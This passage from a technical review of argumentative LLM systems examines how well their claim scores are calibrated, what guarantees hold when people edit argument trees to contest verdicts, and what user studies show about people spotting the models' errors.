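Re-rating one fixed tree twenty times would show how much of the variation comes from the ratings and how much from the arguments. Changing the rating prompt or the evaluator on the same tree would isolate the effect of each. The model's direct confidence in each claim should be measured repeatedly too, as it may be more or less stable than the ArgLLM's score.

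For now, the paraphrase experiment gives a rough guide. If both ratings vary as much as Qwen3-8B's did, the score of a neutral claim with one argument on each side has a standard deviation of about 0.08. In that case, rewording the arguments could easily reverse the label when the score is between 0.42 and 0.58.

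## Whether the scores are calibrated

Repeated runs show how much a score varies, but not whether a score of 0.7 is calibrated. To check that, we need many claims with known answers, so we can see whether about 70% of those that score 0.7 are true. The Kepler claim alone is not enough, because a claim that scores 0.575 could be true or false.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each score and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose an ArgLLM gives 100 claims a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. Scoring every claim 0.5 would also give 0.25. If the system had scored all 100 claims 0.7, its Brier score would have been 0.21. Accuracy is 70% with scores of either 0.9 or 0.7, so it doesn't measure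 the overconfidence.

A low Brier score requires more than calibration. If half the claims are true, a system that scores every claim 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling true claims from false ones, and its Brier score is 0.25. A system that scores half the claims 0.9 and the other half 0.1 is also perfectly calibrated if 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true, but its Brier score is 0.09.

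### Four ways to rate an argument

Zhou and colleagues published Brier scores for ArgLLMs in comparing four ways to get the arguments' base scores. The usual way, direct prompting, is to ask the model for a percentage. The other three are the sampling methods mentioned earlier, which compare ten responses using a smaller model that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another.

*Semantic entropy* groups responses that imply each other. It adds up the language model's probabilities for the responses in each group and calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. Higher entropy means less confidence. For ten responses, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if there are two equally likely meanings, and 2.30 if there are ten.

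*Eccentricity* estimates how likely each response is to imply each of the others and uses these estimates as similarity scores. It then gives every response a position, with similar responses close together, and measures how far the responses lie from their centre. Confidence is lower when the responses are more scattered.

*LUQ*, short for Long-text Uncertainty Quantification, calculates a similarity for each pair of responses from the smaller model's raw scores for implication (*e*) and contradiction (*c*):

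exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

The confidence is the average over all pairs. Unlike the other two methods, LUQ distinguishes responses that contradict each other from responses that merely differ.

A model asked ten times to support the claim that the Earth is round might mention lunar eclipses, ships that sink below the horizon and photographs from space. These are all good reasons, but semantic entropy would count their variety as uncertainty. In a related explanation, Zhou and colleagues say such methods are weak because agreement in meaning is harder to capture in longer texts.

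They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the three sets of claims from the previous sections, at two depths and with both kinds of starting score. That makes 36 configurations, each run once on 500 claims. They could use semantic entropy in only 24 of these, because it needs word probabilities that their software couldn't get from GPT-4o mini.

Direct prompting was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, in 25 configurations, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ came first or tied for first in 10 configurations, and semantic entropy and eccentricity did so in one each. Direct prompting led the runner-up by as much as 14.6 points, and no method beat it by more than 2.8.

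How often direct prompting was best depended on the kind of starting score. With an estimated start, all four methods take the claim's starting score from a direct prompt and differ only in how they rate the arguments. Direct prompting was best in nine of these 18 configurations. With a neutral start, where the arguments' ratings alone determine the final score, it was best or tied in 16 of 18.

### What the conversion to a 0–1 scale did

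The sampling methods produce raw numbers that may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted each method's outputs into 20 bins of equal size and spaced the bins evenly over that range. About 5% of arguments therefore get the lowest rating and 5% the highest, even if nearly all of them are good. An argument's rating also depends on the other arguments in the batch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this binning probably hurt the three methods' accuracy and calibration.

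If ratings were pure noise spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score of a neutral claim with one argument on each side would have a variance of about 0.04. This would raise the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.29. Eccentricity's actual Brier scores in this setting range from 0.269 to 0.310.

The bins explain much less of the difference in accuracy. At depth 1 with a neutral start, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher rating. If supporting and attacking arguments share the same bins, binning keeps their order unless both land in the same bin, which would happen to about one pair in 20 by chance. Eccentricity was right only 46% to 55% of the time in this setting, so most of its failure must come from the method itself. A conversion fitted to claims with known answers might have given all three methods better Brier scores, but it couldn't have made eccentricity's verdicts accurate.

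### Better verdicts with worse scores

The table gives the results for direct prompting at depth 1.

| Model (2025 test) | Claims | Accuracy, neutral start | Brier score, neutral start | Accuracy, estimated start | Brier score, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulClaim | 0.626 | 0.217 | 0.664 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | StrategyClaim | 0.594 | 0.239 | 0.600 | 0.324 |
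| Llama 3.1 8B | MedClaim | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.606 | 0.274 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulClaim | 0.682 | 0.234 | 0.732 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2 9B | StrategyClaim | 0.656 | 0.239 | 0.708 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MedClaim | 0.596 | 0.297 | 0.578 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o mini | TruthfulClaim | 0.748 | 0.170 | 0.816 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o mini | StrategyClaim | 0.646 | 0.204 | 0.742 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o mini | MedClaim | 0.638 | 0.220 | 0.718 | 0.187 |

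An estimated starting score improved both accuracy and the Brier score for GPT-4o mini, whose Brier scores then ranged from 0.135 to 0.201 across the two depths. Llama's Brier score worsened in all six comparisons, although its accuracy rose in five of them. On TruthfulClaim, for example, Llama's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 66.4% while its Brier score worsened from 0.217 to 0.253.

The likely reason is that Llama's estimates of the claims were too extreme. If the two arguments have equal ratings, the score stays where it started, so a false claim has a squared error of 0.25 if it starts at 0.5 and 0.90 if Llama starts it at 0.95. On StrategyClaim, Llama was right 60% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.324. A system with that accuracy would have a similar Brier score, 0.33, if it scored every claim either 0.9 or 0.1. A neutral start mostly hides this overconfidence, because it keeps the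 score near 0.5 unless the two ratings are far apart.

Direct prompting did worse than always giving a score of 0.5 in 11 of the 36 configurations. Seven of these use Llama, and the other four are all of Gemma's results on MedClaim, the highest of which is 0.353.

A stricter comparison is with a system that gives the same verdicts but assigns every one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, *a*. Its Brier score is a × (1 − a). GPT-4o mini is 81.6% accurate on TruthfulClaim, which gives 0.150. Its actual Brier score is lower, at 0.135, so its scores also help to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-4o mini beats this comparison in ten of its 12 configurations, Llama in three and Gemma in none. For most of the smaller models' results, a user would therefore do better to ignore the individual scores and rely on the system's overall accuracy.

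Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that confidence from direct prompting can be well calibrated. This is possible for GPT-4o mini but not established, because a Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. The results for Llama and Gemma are evidence against the conclusion. Direct prompting had the best Brier score of the four methods in 18 configurations, but ten of those used GPT-4o mini. It was best in only eight of the 24 configurations with the other two models, even though the binning put the other methods at a disadvantage.

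### A direct measurement from 2026

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, measured calibration separately, using an ArgLLM as a baseline for their own method. They ran the ArgLLM three times on each of the same 1,500 claims, with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator. Besides the Brier score, they reported the expected calibration error. They calculated it by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averaging the gaps. In the opening example, the gap would be 0.2 for the scores of 0.9 and zero for the scores of 0.7.

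Stan and Napoletano describe the ArgLLM's score as "a margin, not a probability". The ArgLLM was right 78.8% of the time, more often than any other method on these claims, but its calibration error was 0.165. Its Brier score was 0.199, and giving every verdict a confidence of 0.788 would have scored better, at 0.167. On two sets of questions with three or four options, where the system builds a tree for each option, the calibration error was about 0.37.

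They then recalibrated all the methods with isotonic regression, which uses claims with known answers to estimate what share of verdicts is right at each level of confidence. The only constraint is that a higher score can't map to a lower share. They used the same number of labelled claims for each method, about 25. Calibration errors fell sharply for every method, and the recalibrated ArgLLM had the best Brier score. Its raw scores therefore held useful information but were on the wrong scale. This is encouraging for anyone who wants probabilities, because the correction needs so few labelled claims.

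### Why the raw score isn't a probability

The formulas give a reason to expect such errors. From a neutral start, the two original Kepler arguments give the claim a score of 0.575 under DF-QuAD and 0.511 under quadratic energy. Both rules have a formal defence, and they reach the same verdict from the same arguments and ratings, but at most one of these scores can equal the share of such claims that are true. Quadratic energy also can't raise a neutral claim with one supporting argument above 0.75, even if 95% of the claims with that score are true.

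Some builders of such systems say that their scores are not probabilities. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, score arguments about how to classify data from heating and cooling equipment, and call the results "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Under their rule, an argument with no supporters or attackers gets a strength of 0.5 if its base score is 0, and 0.73 if its base score is 1. This is harmless if the scores are only used to pick the best candidate, but it would mislead anyone who read 0.5 as an even chance.

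Still, ArgLLM scores could behave like probabilities in one respect. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and both formulas guarantee this if the ratings carry over. Suppose a claim starts at b, and its supporters lead its attackers by enough to move it a fraction m of the way to 1. For DF-QuAD, m is the lead itself, and for quadratic energy it is the fraction h. The negation starts at 1 − b, and every argument changes sides, so its attackers lead by the same amount:

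claim: b + (1 − b) × m

negation: (1 − b) − (1 − b) × m

The last terms cancel and the sum is 1. The same holds if the attackers are stronger. For Kepler, the claim gets 0.575 and its negation 0.425. Adding a second layer doesn't change this, because each argument keeps the same replies. So if an ArgLLM's scores for a claim and its negation don't sum to 1, the fault is in what the language model supplied.

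In practice, an ArgLLM given "Kepler's works were never banned in Spain" writes and rates new arguments instead of reusing the earlier ratings. If it rated the new supporter 0.80 and the new attacker 0.75, the negation would score 0.525. The system would then classify both the claim and its negation as true, with scores that sum to 1.10.

An argument against a claim may not support the claim's negation equally well. The original attacking argument was that, without precise records, nobody can confirm a ban. That is a reason to doubt the claim, but missing records make it equally hard to confirm that there was *no* ban. A model could reasonably rate this argument 0.70 against the claim and much lower in favour of the negation. Argument strength can therefore differ from probability even if the model makes no mistake.

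Scores that don't sum to 1 are also less accurate than they could be. *Are language models rational?* (2024) recounts a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that, whenever a set of probabilities breaks the axioms of probability, some set that obeys them has a lower Brier score whatever the facts are. In the Kepler example, replacing 0.575 and 0.525 with 0.525 and 0.475 lowers the total squared error from 0.456 to 0.451 if Spain did ban the works, and from 0.556 to 0.551 if it didn't.

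### Testing claims against their negations

Freedman and Toni (2025) ran this test on ArgLLMs in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They had GPT-4o write claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one, and the researchers checked them all by hand. The test only checks whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, so it doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

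The study compared direct prompting, step-by-step prompting and a depth-2 ArgLLM with an estimated start, using seven models from 2024 and earlier. Most models were tested on 400 claims, and GPT-4o on 100. The scores for a claim and its negation should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by more than 0.1 in 71% of pairs for the ArgLLM and about 73% for the other two methods. With GPT-4o mini, this failure rate was 57% for the ArgLLM and 53% for direct prompting. Arguments reduced the rate from 94% to 72% for Llama 3 and increased it from 66% to 84% for the first Gemma model.

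The comparison slightly favours the simpler methods, because Freedman and Toni averaged five answers for each of those but could generate only one tree per claim for the ArgLLM. Random variation between trees would add to the ArgLLM's errors.

Adding a condition to a claim can't make it more likely, so the specific version should score lower than the original. It did in 58% of pairs, both with the ArgLLM and with direct prompting. The general version scored higher than the original in 73% of pairs with the ArgLLM and 72% with direct prompting. Ties count as failures, which penalises models that give round numbers. Arguments most clearly helped GPT-4o mini, whose success rate rose from 63% to 69% on specific versions and from 77% to 84% on general ones.

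Both tests are needed because a system that scores every claim 0.5 passes the negation test perfectly but never ranks a specific claim below a general one.

Newer models handle negation better, at least on simpler tasks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked separately how likely it was that each label applied and that it didn't. The two probabilities the model wrote should sum to 1, and their sum was off by 0.122 on average. Only 11.9% of pairs were off by more than 0.1, but those errors were large, and in 47 of 480 pairs the model favoured both a statement and its negation. The model was consistent on the other pairs partly because its answers were coarse. 70% of its probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95, which sum to 1 when it gives one of each.

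The average miss rose to 0.293 when the researchers instead used Qwen's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. For Jev, the decision model that Han and colleagues used to score passages, the miss was only 0.064. But Jev's probabilities for the three labels, asked about one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average. An ArgLLM that takes its starting scores from such a model would start most claims a little too high. Li and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5 satisfies the negation rule almost perfectly, so the failures of 2024 are avoidable for the estimated starting score. They could still return if an ArgLLM writes new arguments for the negation.

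### Stated confidence in newer models

Better inputs could also improve calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Some questions were unanswerable without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, guessing at random with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, so the benchmark's Brier scores aren't comparable with those for true-or-false claims.

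Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Giving that confidence for every answer would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence was informative. But five of the 15 models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, scored 0.367. Larger models did better within each generation, though newer models weren't always better than older ones. Most published ArgLLM results come from small models, so the method may work better with a better evaluator than those results suggest, but this would need to be tested.

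Training can help too. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after training on calibration, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that if a model starts out giving nearly the same confidence every time, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. The researchers therefore first train the model to use a wider range of confidence levels.

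Neither result is about arguments, and confidence can also be calibrated to the model's own uncertainty rather than to the facts. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of 16 models' answers reflected the models' own uncertainty. They measured that uncertainty by generating 20 more answers and checking whether these agreed with the first. The models mostly failed, and methods designed to match confidence to the facts could make the mismatch worse. An ArgLLM's ratings could likewise become better calibrated to the facts without better reflecting the model's own uncertainty.

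### What a proper test would include

The basic tool for checking calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots the share of claims that are true against the score. A calibrated system follows the diagonal. Unlike a single Brier score, the diagram can show whether a system is overconfident everywhere or only near 0 and 1. Stan and Napoletano include one, in which the ArgLLM's scores depart from the diagonal. A reliable diagram requires many claims. If 500 claims fall evenly into ten bins and 70% of the claims in one bin are true, that bin's margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Scores from a neutral start cluster around 0.5, so the outer bins would hold fewer claims and be even less certain.

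Testing the ratings requires labels for individual arguments. Zhou and colleagues see it as an advantage that ArgLLMs let them compare rating methods using only labels for the claims, but two bad ratings can cancel out and leave the claim's score correct. To label the arguments, people would have to judge whether each one is true and, separately, how strongly it bears on the claim. Only the first judgement gives a frequency to calibrate against. If the ratings are calibrated, about 70% of the arguments rated 0.7 for truth should be true. Wadhwa and colleagues call their tournament between arguments "calibration", but it ranks the arguments and doesn't match their strengths to any such frequency.

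*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a small example of how labelling could be done. One person rated how strongly each of 100 statements leaned to one side, from 0 to 1. For each language model, the researchers used 80 of the statements to fit a single number that makes all the model's ratings more or less extreme, then tested the result on the other 20. The calibration error fell from 0.103 to 0.046 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.081 to 0.033 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty test statements and one annotator are too few to rely on, but the design is sound because the test statements were not used in the fitting.

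Recalibrated claim scores need the same separation. They also need a new fit whenever the evaluator, the formula, the depth or the kind of starting score changes, since each can change what a score of 0.7 means. Recalibration can't add information, however. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), one correction reduced GPT-5 mini's calibration error on a set of central-bank texts from 0.222 to 0.030, but its Brier score only improved from 0.276 to 0.229. The model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after the correction, but was not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

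Calibration also depends on the share of claims that are true. The three standard sets are half true by design, and the claims a fact-checker receives are unlikely to have the same split. Suppose that 80% of the claims that score 0.8 in a balanced set are true, odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of incoming claims are true, and the system scores true and false claims as it did before, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9. Only about 31% of the claims that score 0.8 would be true.

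Finally, the test set should contain the negation of every claim, because recalibration can break the one guarantee that the formulas provide, which is that the scores of a claim and its negation sum to 1. For example, if the fitted curve maps 0.575 to 0.70 and 0.425 to 0.40, the two scores now sum to 1.10. Fitting the curve to claims and negations together, and requiring its outputs for s and 1 − s to sum to 1 for every score s, would prevent this.

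## Whether people can correct the result

A person who reads the tree can sometimes see that a particular argument is nonsense. Recalibration can't show this, though it can make a set of scores more reliable on average. Telling a chatbot that its reasoning is wrong may or may not change its next answer. Correcting an ArgLLM is more predictable, because Freedman and colleagues prove that anyone who edits its tree can know in advance which way the score can move.

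### Two guarantees about direction

The first guarantee covers changing a rating, and the second covers adding an argument. Here τ(x) is the base score of an argument x, σ is the claim's final strength before the edit, and σ′ is its final strength afterwards. As before, x favours the claim if the path from x to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and otherwise opposes it.

*Base score contestability* means that if someone raises τ(x) and changes nothing else, then

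σ′ ≥ σ if x favours the claim

σ′ ≤ σ if x opposes the claim

*Argument relation contestability* means the same inequalities hold if someone adds x to the tree as a new supporter or attacker. The inequalities reverse if someone lowers a rating or deletes an argument.

DF-QuAD satisfies both properties, and the proof traces the effect of an edit up the tree. Raising an argument's base score never lowers its own final strength. If the argument supports its parent, the parent's strength can't fall either, and if it attacks its parent, the parent's strength can't rise. Each attack on the path to the claim reverses the direction of the change and each support preserves it, so the claim's strength can't fall if the path contains an even number of attacks. Adding an argument works the same way. An argument with a base score of 0 has no effect on its parent, so adding one with a base score of 0.7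 is equivalent to raising its base score from 0 to 0.7.

Suppose a claim starts at a neutral 0.5, with a supporting argument rated 0.6 and an attacking argument rated 0.9. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.35, so the claim counts as false. A reader notices that the attacking argument rests on a fallacy and lowers its rating to 0.5. The score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55, and the claim counts as true.

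Freedman and colleagues give a real example with the same change of rating. Mixtral had wrongly classified a claim from StrategyClaim as false. Lowering the attacking argument's rating from 0.9 to 0.5, because its reasoning was fallacious, corrected the verdict. In a second example, adding a supporting argument changed the verdict from "False" to "True". These examples illustrate the method but don't show how often such corrections succeed.

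Both guarantees allow an edit to have no effect, which can happen under DF-QuAD once one side has reached its maximum strength of 1. Freedman and colleagues also define stronger versions, in which the score must change, and state that quadratic energy satisfies them whenever the claim's final strength isn't 1. There are a few other exceptions. For example, if the model gives a first-layer argument a base score of 0, which the rating prompt allows, attacks on that argument can't lower it any further, so strengthening them changes nothing. The change can also be small. In the worked example, quadratic energy would raise the score only from 0.459 to 0.505.

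### What the guarantees leave open

The guarantees cover only the direction in which an edit moves the claim's score, so a mistaken edit has the same effect as a correct one. If the attacking argument were sound and a reader lowered its score to 0.5 only because they disliked its conclusion, the claim's score would still rise to 0.55, and the verdict would be wrong.

A good edit may also be too weak to change the verdict. If the model had estimated the claim's starting score at 0.2, the same correction would raise the final score from 0.14 to 0.28, and the claim would still be judged false. To change the verdict, the reader would have to lower the attacking argument's score below 0.225 or change the starting score.

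The proof also assumes a tree, in which each argument reaches the claim by only one path. In other graphs, a single document might support one argument for the claim and another against it, so raising its rating would push the score up through one and down through the other. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study more general graphs in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, but they offer no guarantee about which way the score will move when an argument has several paths to the claim. This matters for systems such as ArgRAG, whose graphs needn't be trees.

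Finally, the edit changes only one tree. If the language model commits the same fallacy in an argument about the next claim, it may well rate that argument 0.9 again.

### Finding the argument to change

*ArgLLM-App* supports both kinds of edit. Users can also type information into a chat, and the system turns it into supporters or attackers of the relevant arguments. To do this, the language model interprets the text and selects where to add it. The guarantees apply only after that step, so a user who types an objection can't be certain that it will lower the score.

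The app also lets users choose among three gradual semantics before they start. The verdict from the depth-2 Kepler tree was false under DF-QuAD and true under quadratic energy, so a user could reverse a verdict like that one by choosing a different semantics, which isn't really a correction because the user hasn't disputed any argument.

In a large tree, the user first has to work out which arguments matter. Freedman and colleagues suggest using attribution methods, which measure each argument's influence, so that people need to check only the most significant parts. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, describe three ways to measure it:

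- Removal, which ARGORA also uses, records how much the score changes without the argument.
- The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.
- The Shapley value is the argument's average contribution when it joins every possible subset of the other arguments.

Removal values and Shapley values can give very different impressions of an argument's importance. Suppose a claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and has two supporters, both rated 0.9, and no attackers. DF-QuAD gives it a score of 0.995. Removing either supporter lowers the score only to 0.95, so each has a removal value of 0.045 and looks unimportant, although together they raised the score by 0.495. The Shapley value divides that total equally, giving each supporter about 0.248. If the two supporters are paraphrases of the same bad argument, a user who relies on removal values could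 easily overlook both.

Users may also want to know why one option beat another. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an animal has stripes and eats plants, and the system scores "zebra" at 0.875 and "horse" at 0.5. Both features support "zebra", but eating plants also supports "horse", so stripes better explain why the system favors zebra over horse. The method subtracts an argument's influence on "horse" from its influence on "zebra". When influence is measured by removing the argument, stripes widen the gap between the two scores by 0.375, while eating plants narrows it by 0.125. This method would suit a doctor comparing two treatments. Only the version based on removal guarantees that deleting an argument with a positive value will narrow the gap.

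Counterfactual explanations instead show which changes to the base scores would change the decision. In the worked correction, the claim is judged true once the attacking argument's rating falls below 0.6, so a reader needn't argue over whether 0.9 should be 0.8.

None of these methods can show that an influential argument is wrong, or assign any influence to an argument that the model left out.

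### Disputing relevance instead of strength

Sometimes a reader accepts an argument but thinks it has little to do with the claim. In their 2025 paper, Yin and colleagues let people express this by changing the weight on the arrow between an argument and its parent, as in the weighted graphs that Han and colleagues use for debates. In the worked example, reducing the weight on the attack from 1 to about 0.56 gives 0.55, the same result as lowering the attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5. A reader would make the first edit to object to the argument's relevance and the second to object to its strength.

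*GroundWork* (2026), a graph that a person and a language model can both work on, separates the two more fully. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, which treats the evidence and the principle connecting it to the claim as separate parts, so a user could accept the evidence but reject the principle.

Yin and colleagues also work backward from the score the user wants. Their algorithm calculates how sensitive the score is to each weight, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats until the score is within 0.01 of the target. They tested it on 100 random graphs at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 arguments, under three gradual semantics. It reached every target, and average running times stayed under 1.5 seconds.

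Every target was reachable, because each was the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores that the weights allowed. With supporters rated 0.6 and attackers rated 0.9, a neutral claim can end anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8. But in Yin and colleagues' own motivating example, a film scores 0.827 and a user wants it to score 0.3, which seems to be out of range. Removing the support from its acting, the most influential criterion, lowers the score only to 0.802, and by the printed figures no set of weights can bring it below about 0.78.

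Starting from the desired score makes sense for film recommendations, since users are the authorities on their own taste. It is a strange way to correct a mistake about a factual claim, because the algorithm could make a false claim score 0.9, if that score is attainable, by finding weights that nobody has reason to believe.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

ArgEval, the system for recommending brain tumour treatments, addresses the problem of repeated mistakes. It uses the same general trees for all patients, so an edit made for one patient affects every later patient who meets the same conditions. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls this global contestability. Under its definition, correcting one case can improve the system's performance on others, but is not guaranteed to.

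The researchers built the trees from four clinical guidelines and tested nine treatments on 360 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. The researchers used rules reviewed by an oncologist to label each of the 3,240 patient-treatment pairs "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". A score matched "recommended" if it was between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" if it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" if it was between 0 and 0.5.

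| System | Matching labels, gpt-oss-20b | Matching labels, Qwen3-30B | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLM adapted to several treatments | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, eight versions per model | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval's best version did slightly better than every alternative, and it needed much less computation per patient because the trees were built in advance. But its results depended heavily on the settings, since a flaw in a general tree affects every patient. For the same reason, correcting a general tree can improve the results for every patient.

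To test this, the researchers chose a middling version of ArgEval, which used gpt-oss-20b and matched 80.1% of the labels. They corrected its recommendations for one patient, for whom it had wrongly favoured surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy. For the radiotherapy, they slightly raised the ratings of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. For surgery, they rewrote the descriptions of two patient details so that the language model would treat a tumour in the thalamus as ruling it out. Agreement with the labels over all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, a net gain of about 251 labels. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

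This is good evidence that one correction can help in other cases, but the test was favourable. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the same fix could apply to 120 of them, and real patients are less regular. The corrected system also matched only about three more labels than gpt-oss-20b did when asked directly. The researchers knew the right answers and how the system worked, which a busy doctor may not. The surgery correction worked by changing what the language model extracted from patients' descriptions, and the guarantees about direction don't cover that step.

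In a shared tree, bad corrections spread as well as good ones. If a doctor lowers the rating of a sound argument because of one unusual patient, the recommendation may get worse for everyone that argument applies to.

### Controlling which corrections last

Akhtar and Freeman (2026) propose a design for labelling data from heating and cooling equipment in which several AI agents argue over a label. A data steward, the employee responsible for the label, can accept, reject, change or add arguments before the system saves the result. The system records the original arguments, each edit, the steward's name and the reason. A correction becomes a precedent for later cases only after it passes a separate check. A reviewer can later withdraw the precedent, and the system then flags the decisions that relied on it.

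In one worked case, a sensor's name contains "DISCH". One agent takes this to mean discharge air, but the manual shows that the sensor measures mixed air. The two labels start with nearly equal margins, 0.045 for discharge air and 0.044 for mixed air. The steward rejects an argument against mixed air that relies only on the abbreviation, which raises the margin for mixed air to 0.821. Adding an argument that cites the manual raises it to 1.758.

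The display can make these comparison scores look like probabilities. The software rescales the first two margins to 1.00 and 0.99, so a reader could mistake a near tie for high confidence in both labels. Under the scores' formula, deleting an argument also has much more effect than lowering its rating. Under DF-QuAD, a user can neutralise an unsupported argument by rating it 0, but here the steward has to reject it outright.

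The equipment and ratings in these examples are invented, and the check on precedents is still a proposal. Akhtar and Freeman state that nobody has measured how the design affects reviewers' workload or the quality of their decisions.

### Whether people find the mistakes

All of this depends on people noticing errors. There seems to be no published user study of whether they do with an ArgLLM, so the best evidence comes from experiments with related kinds of help.

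*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested something close to a depth-1 tree without scores. Participants judged claims after reading ChatGPT's explanations of why each claim was true and why it was false. Those who saw both explanations were less likely to adopt the model's errors than those who saw only one. But when the single explanation was correct, people who saw only that one were right 87% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw both. Two-sided explanations were also not significantly better than showing people retrieved passages. Some participants judged correctly because they spotted factual errors in the wrong explanation, which is the skill people need to contest an argument. Others just found the correct explanation more compelling or thorough, which won't help when the wrong one is better written.

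Two studies tested systems that give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that this improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary recommendations, though people became slightly more likely to reject good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants saw the evidence only if they chose to, and they made limited use of it, which may explain the difference. An ArgLLM gives a verdict as well as arguments, so people have even less need to read the arguments.

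*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this over-reliance. The same may not happen with an ArgLLM, where the arguments are supposed to contradict each other.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a more encouraging fact-checking experiment from the same year. It reports that explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and that people often used the underlying evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. This favours systems that draw their arguments from documents, because when a model writes arguments from memory, users have to search elsewhere for evidence to check them against.

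People may also struggle with the graph itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), participants who read dialogues could usually tell which statements were related but had more trouble saying how. An ArgLLM labels the links, but if it marks an attack as support, the argument counts for the wrong side. The study suggests readers could miss this error.

Live argument may help people correct a result more than a finished tree does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. In one of its formats, the judge can question a model that is defending an assigned statement. A user can add an objection to an ArgLLM's tree but can't question it.

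*Graphionale* (2026) includes a user experiment on how graphs of a model's rationales affect decisions, so experiments of this kind are clearly practical. For an ArgLLM, researchers could plant known errors in some of the argument trees, then compare editable trees with direct answers. Another group could read the same arguments without scores. The researchers should count both the planted errors that people fix and the sound arguments that people wrongly mark down.
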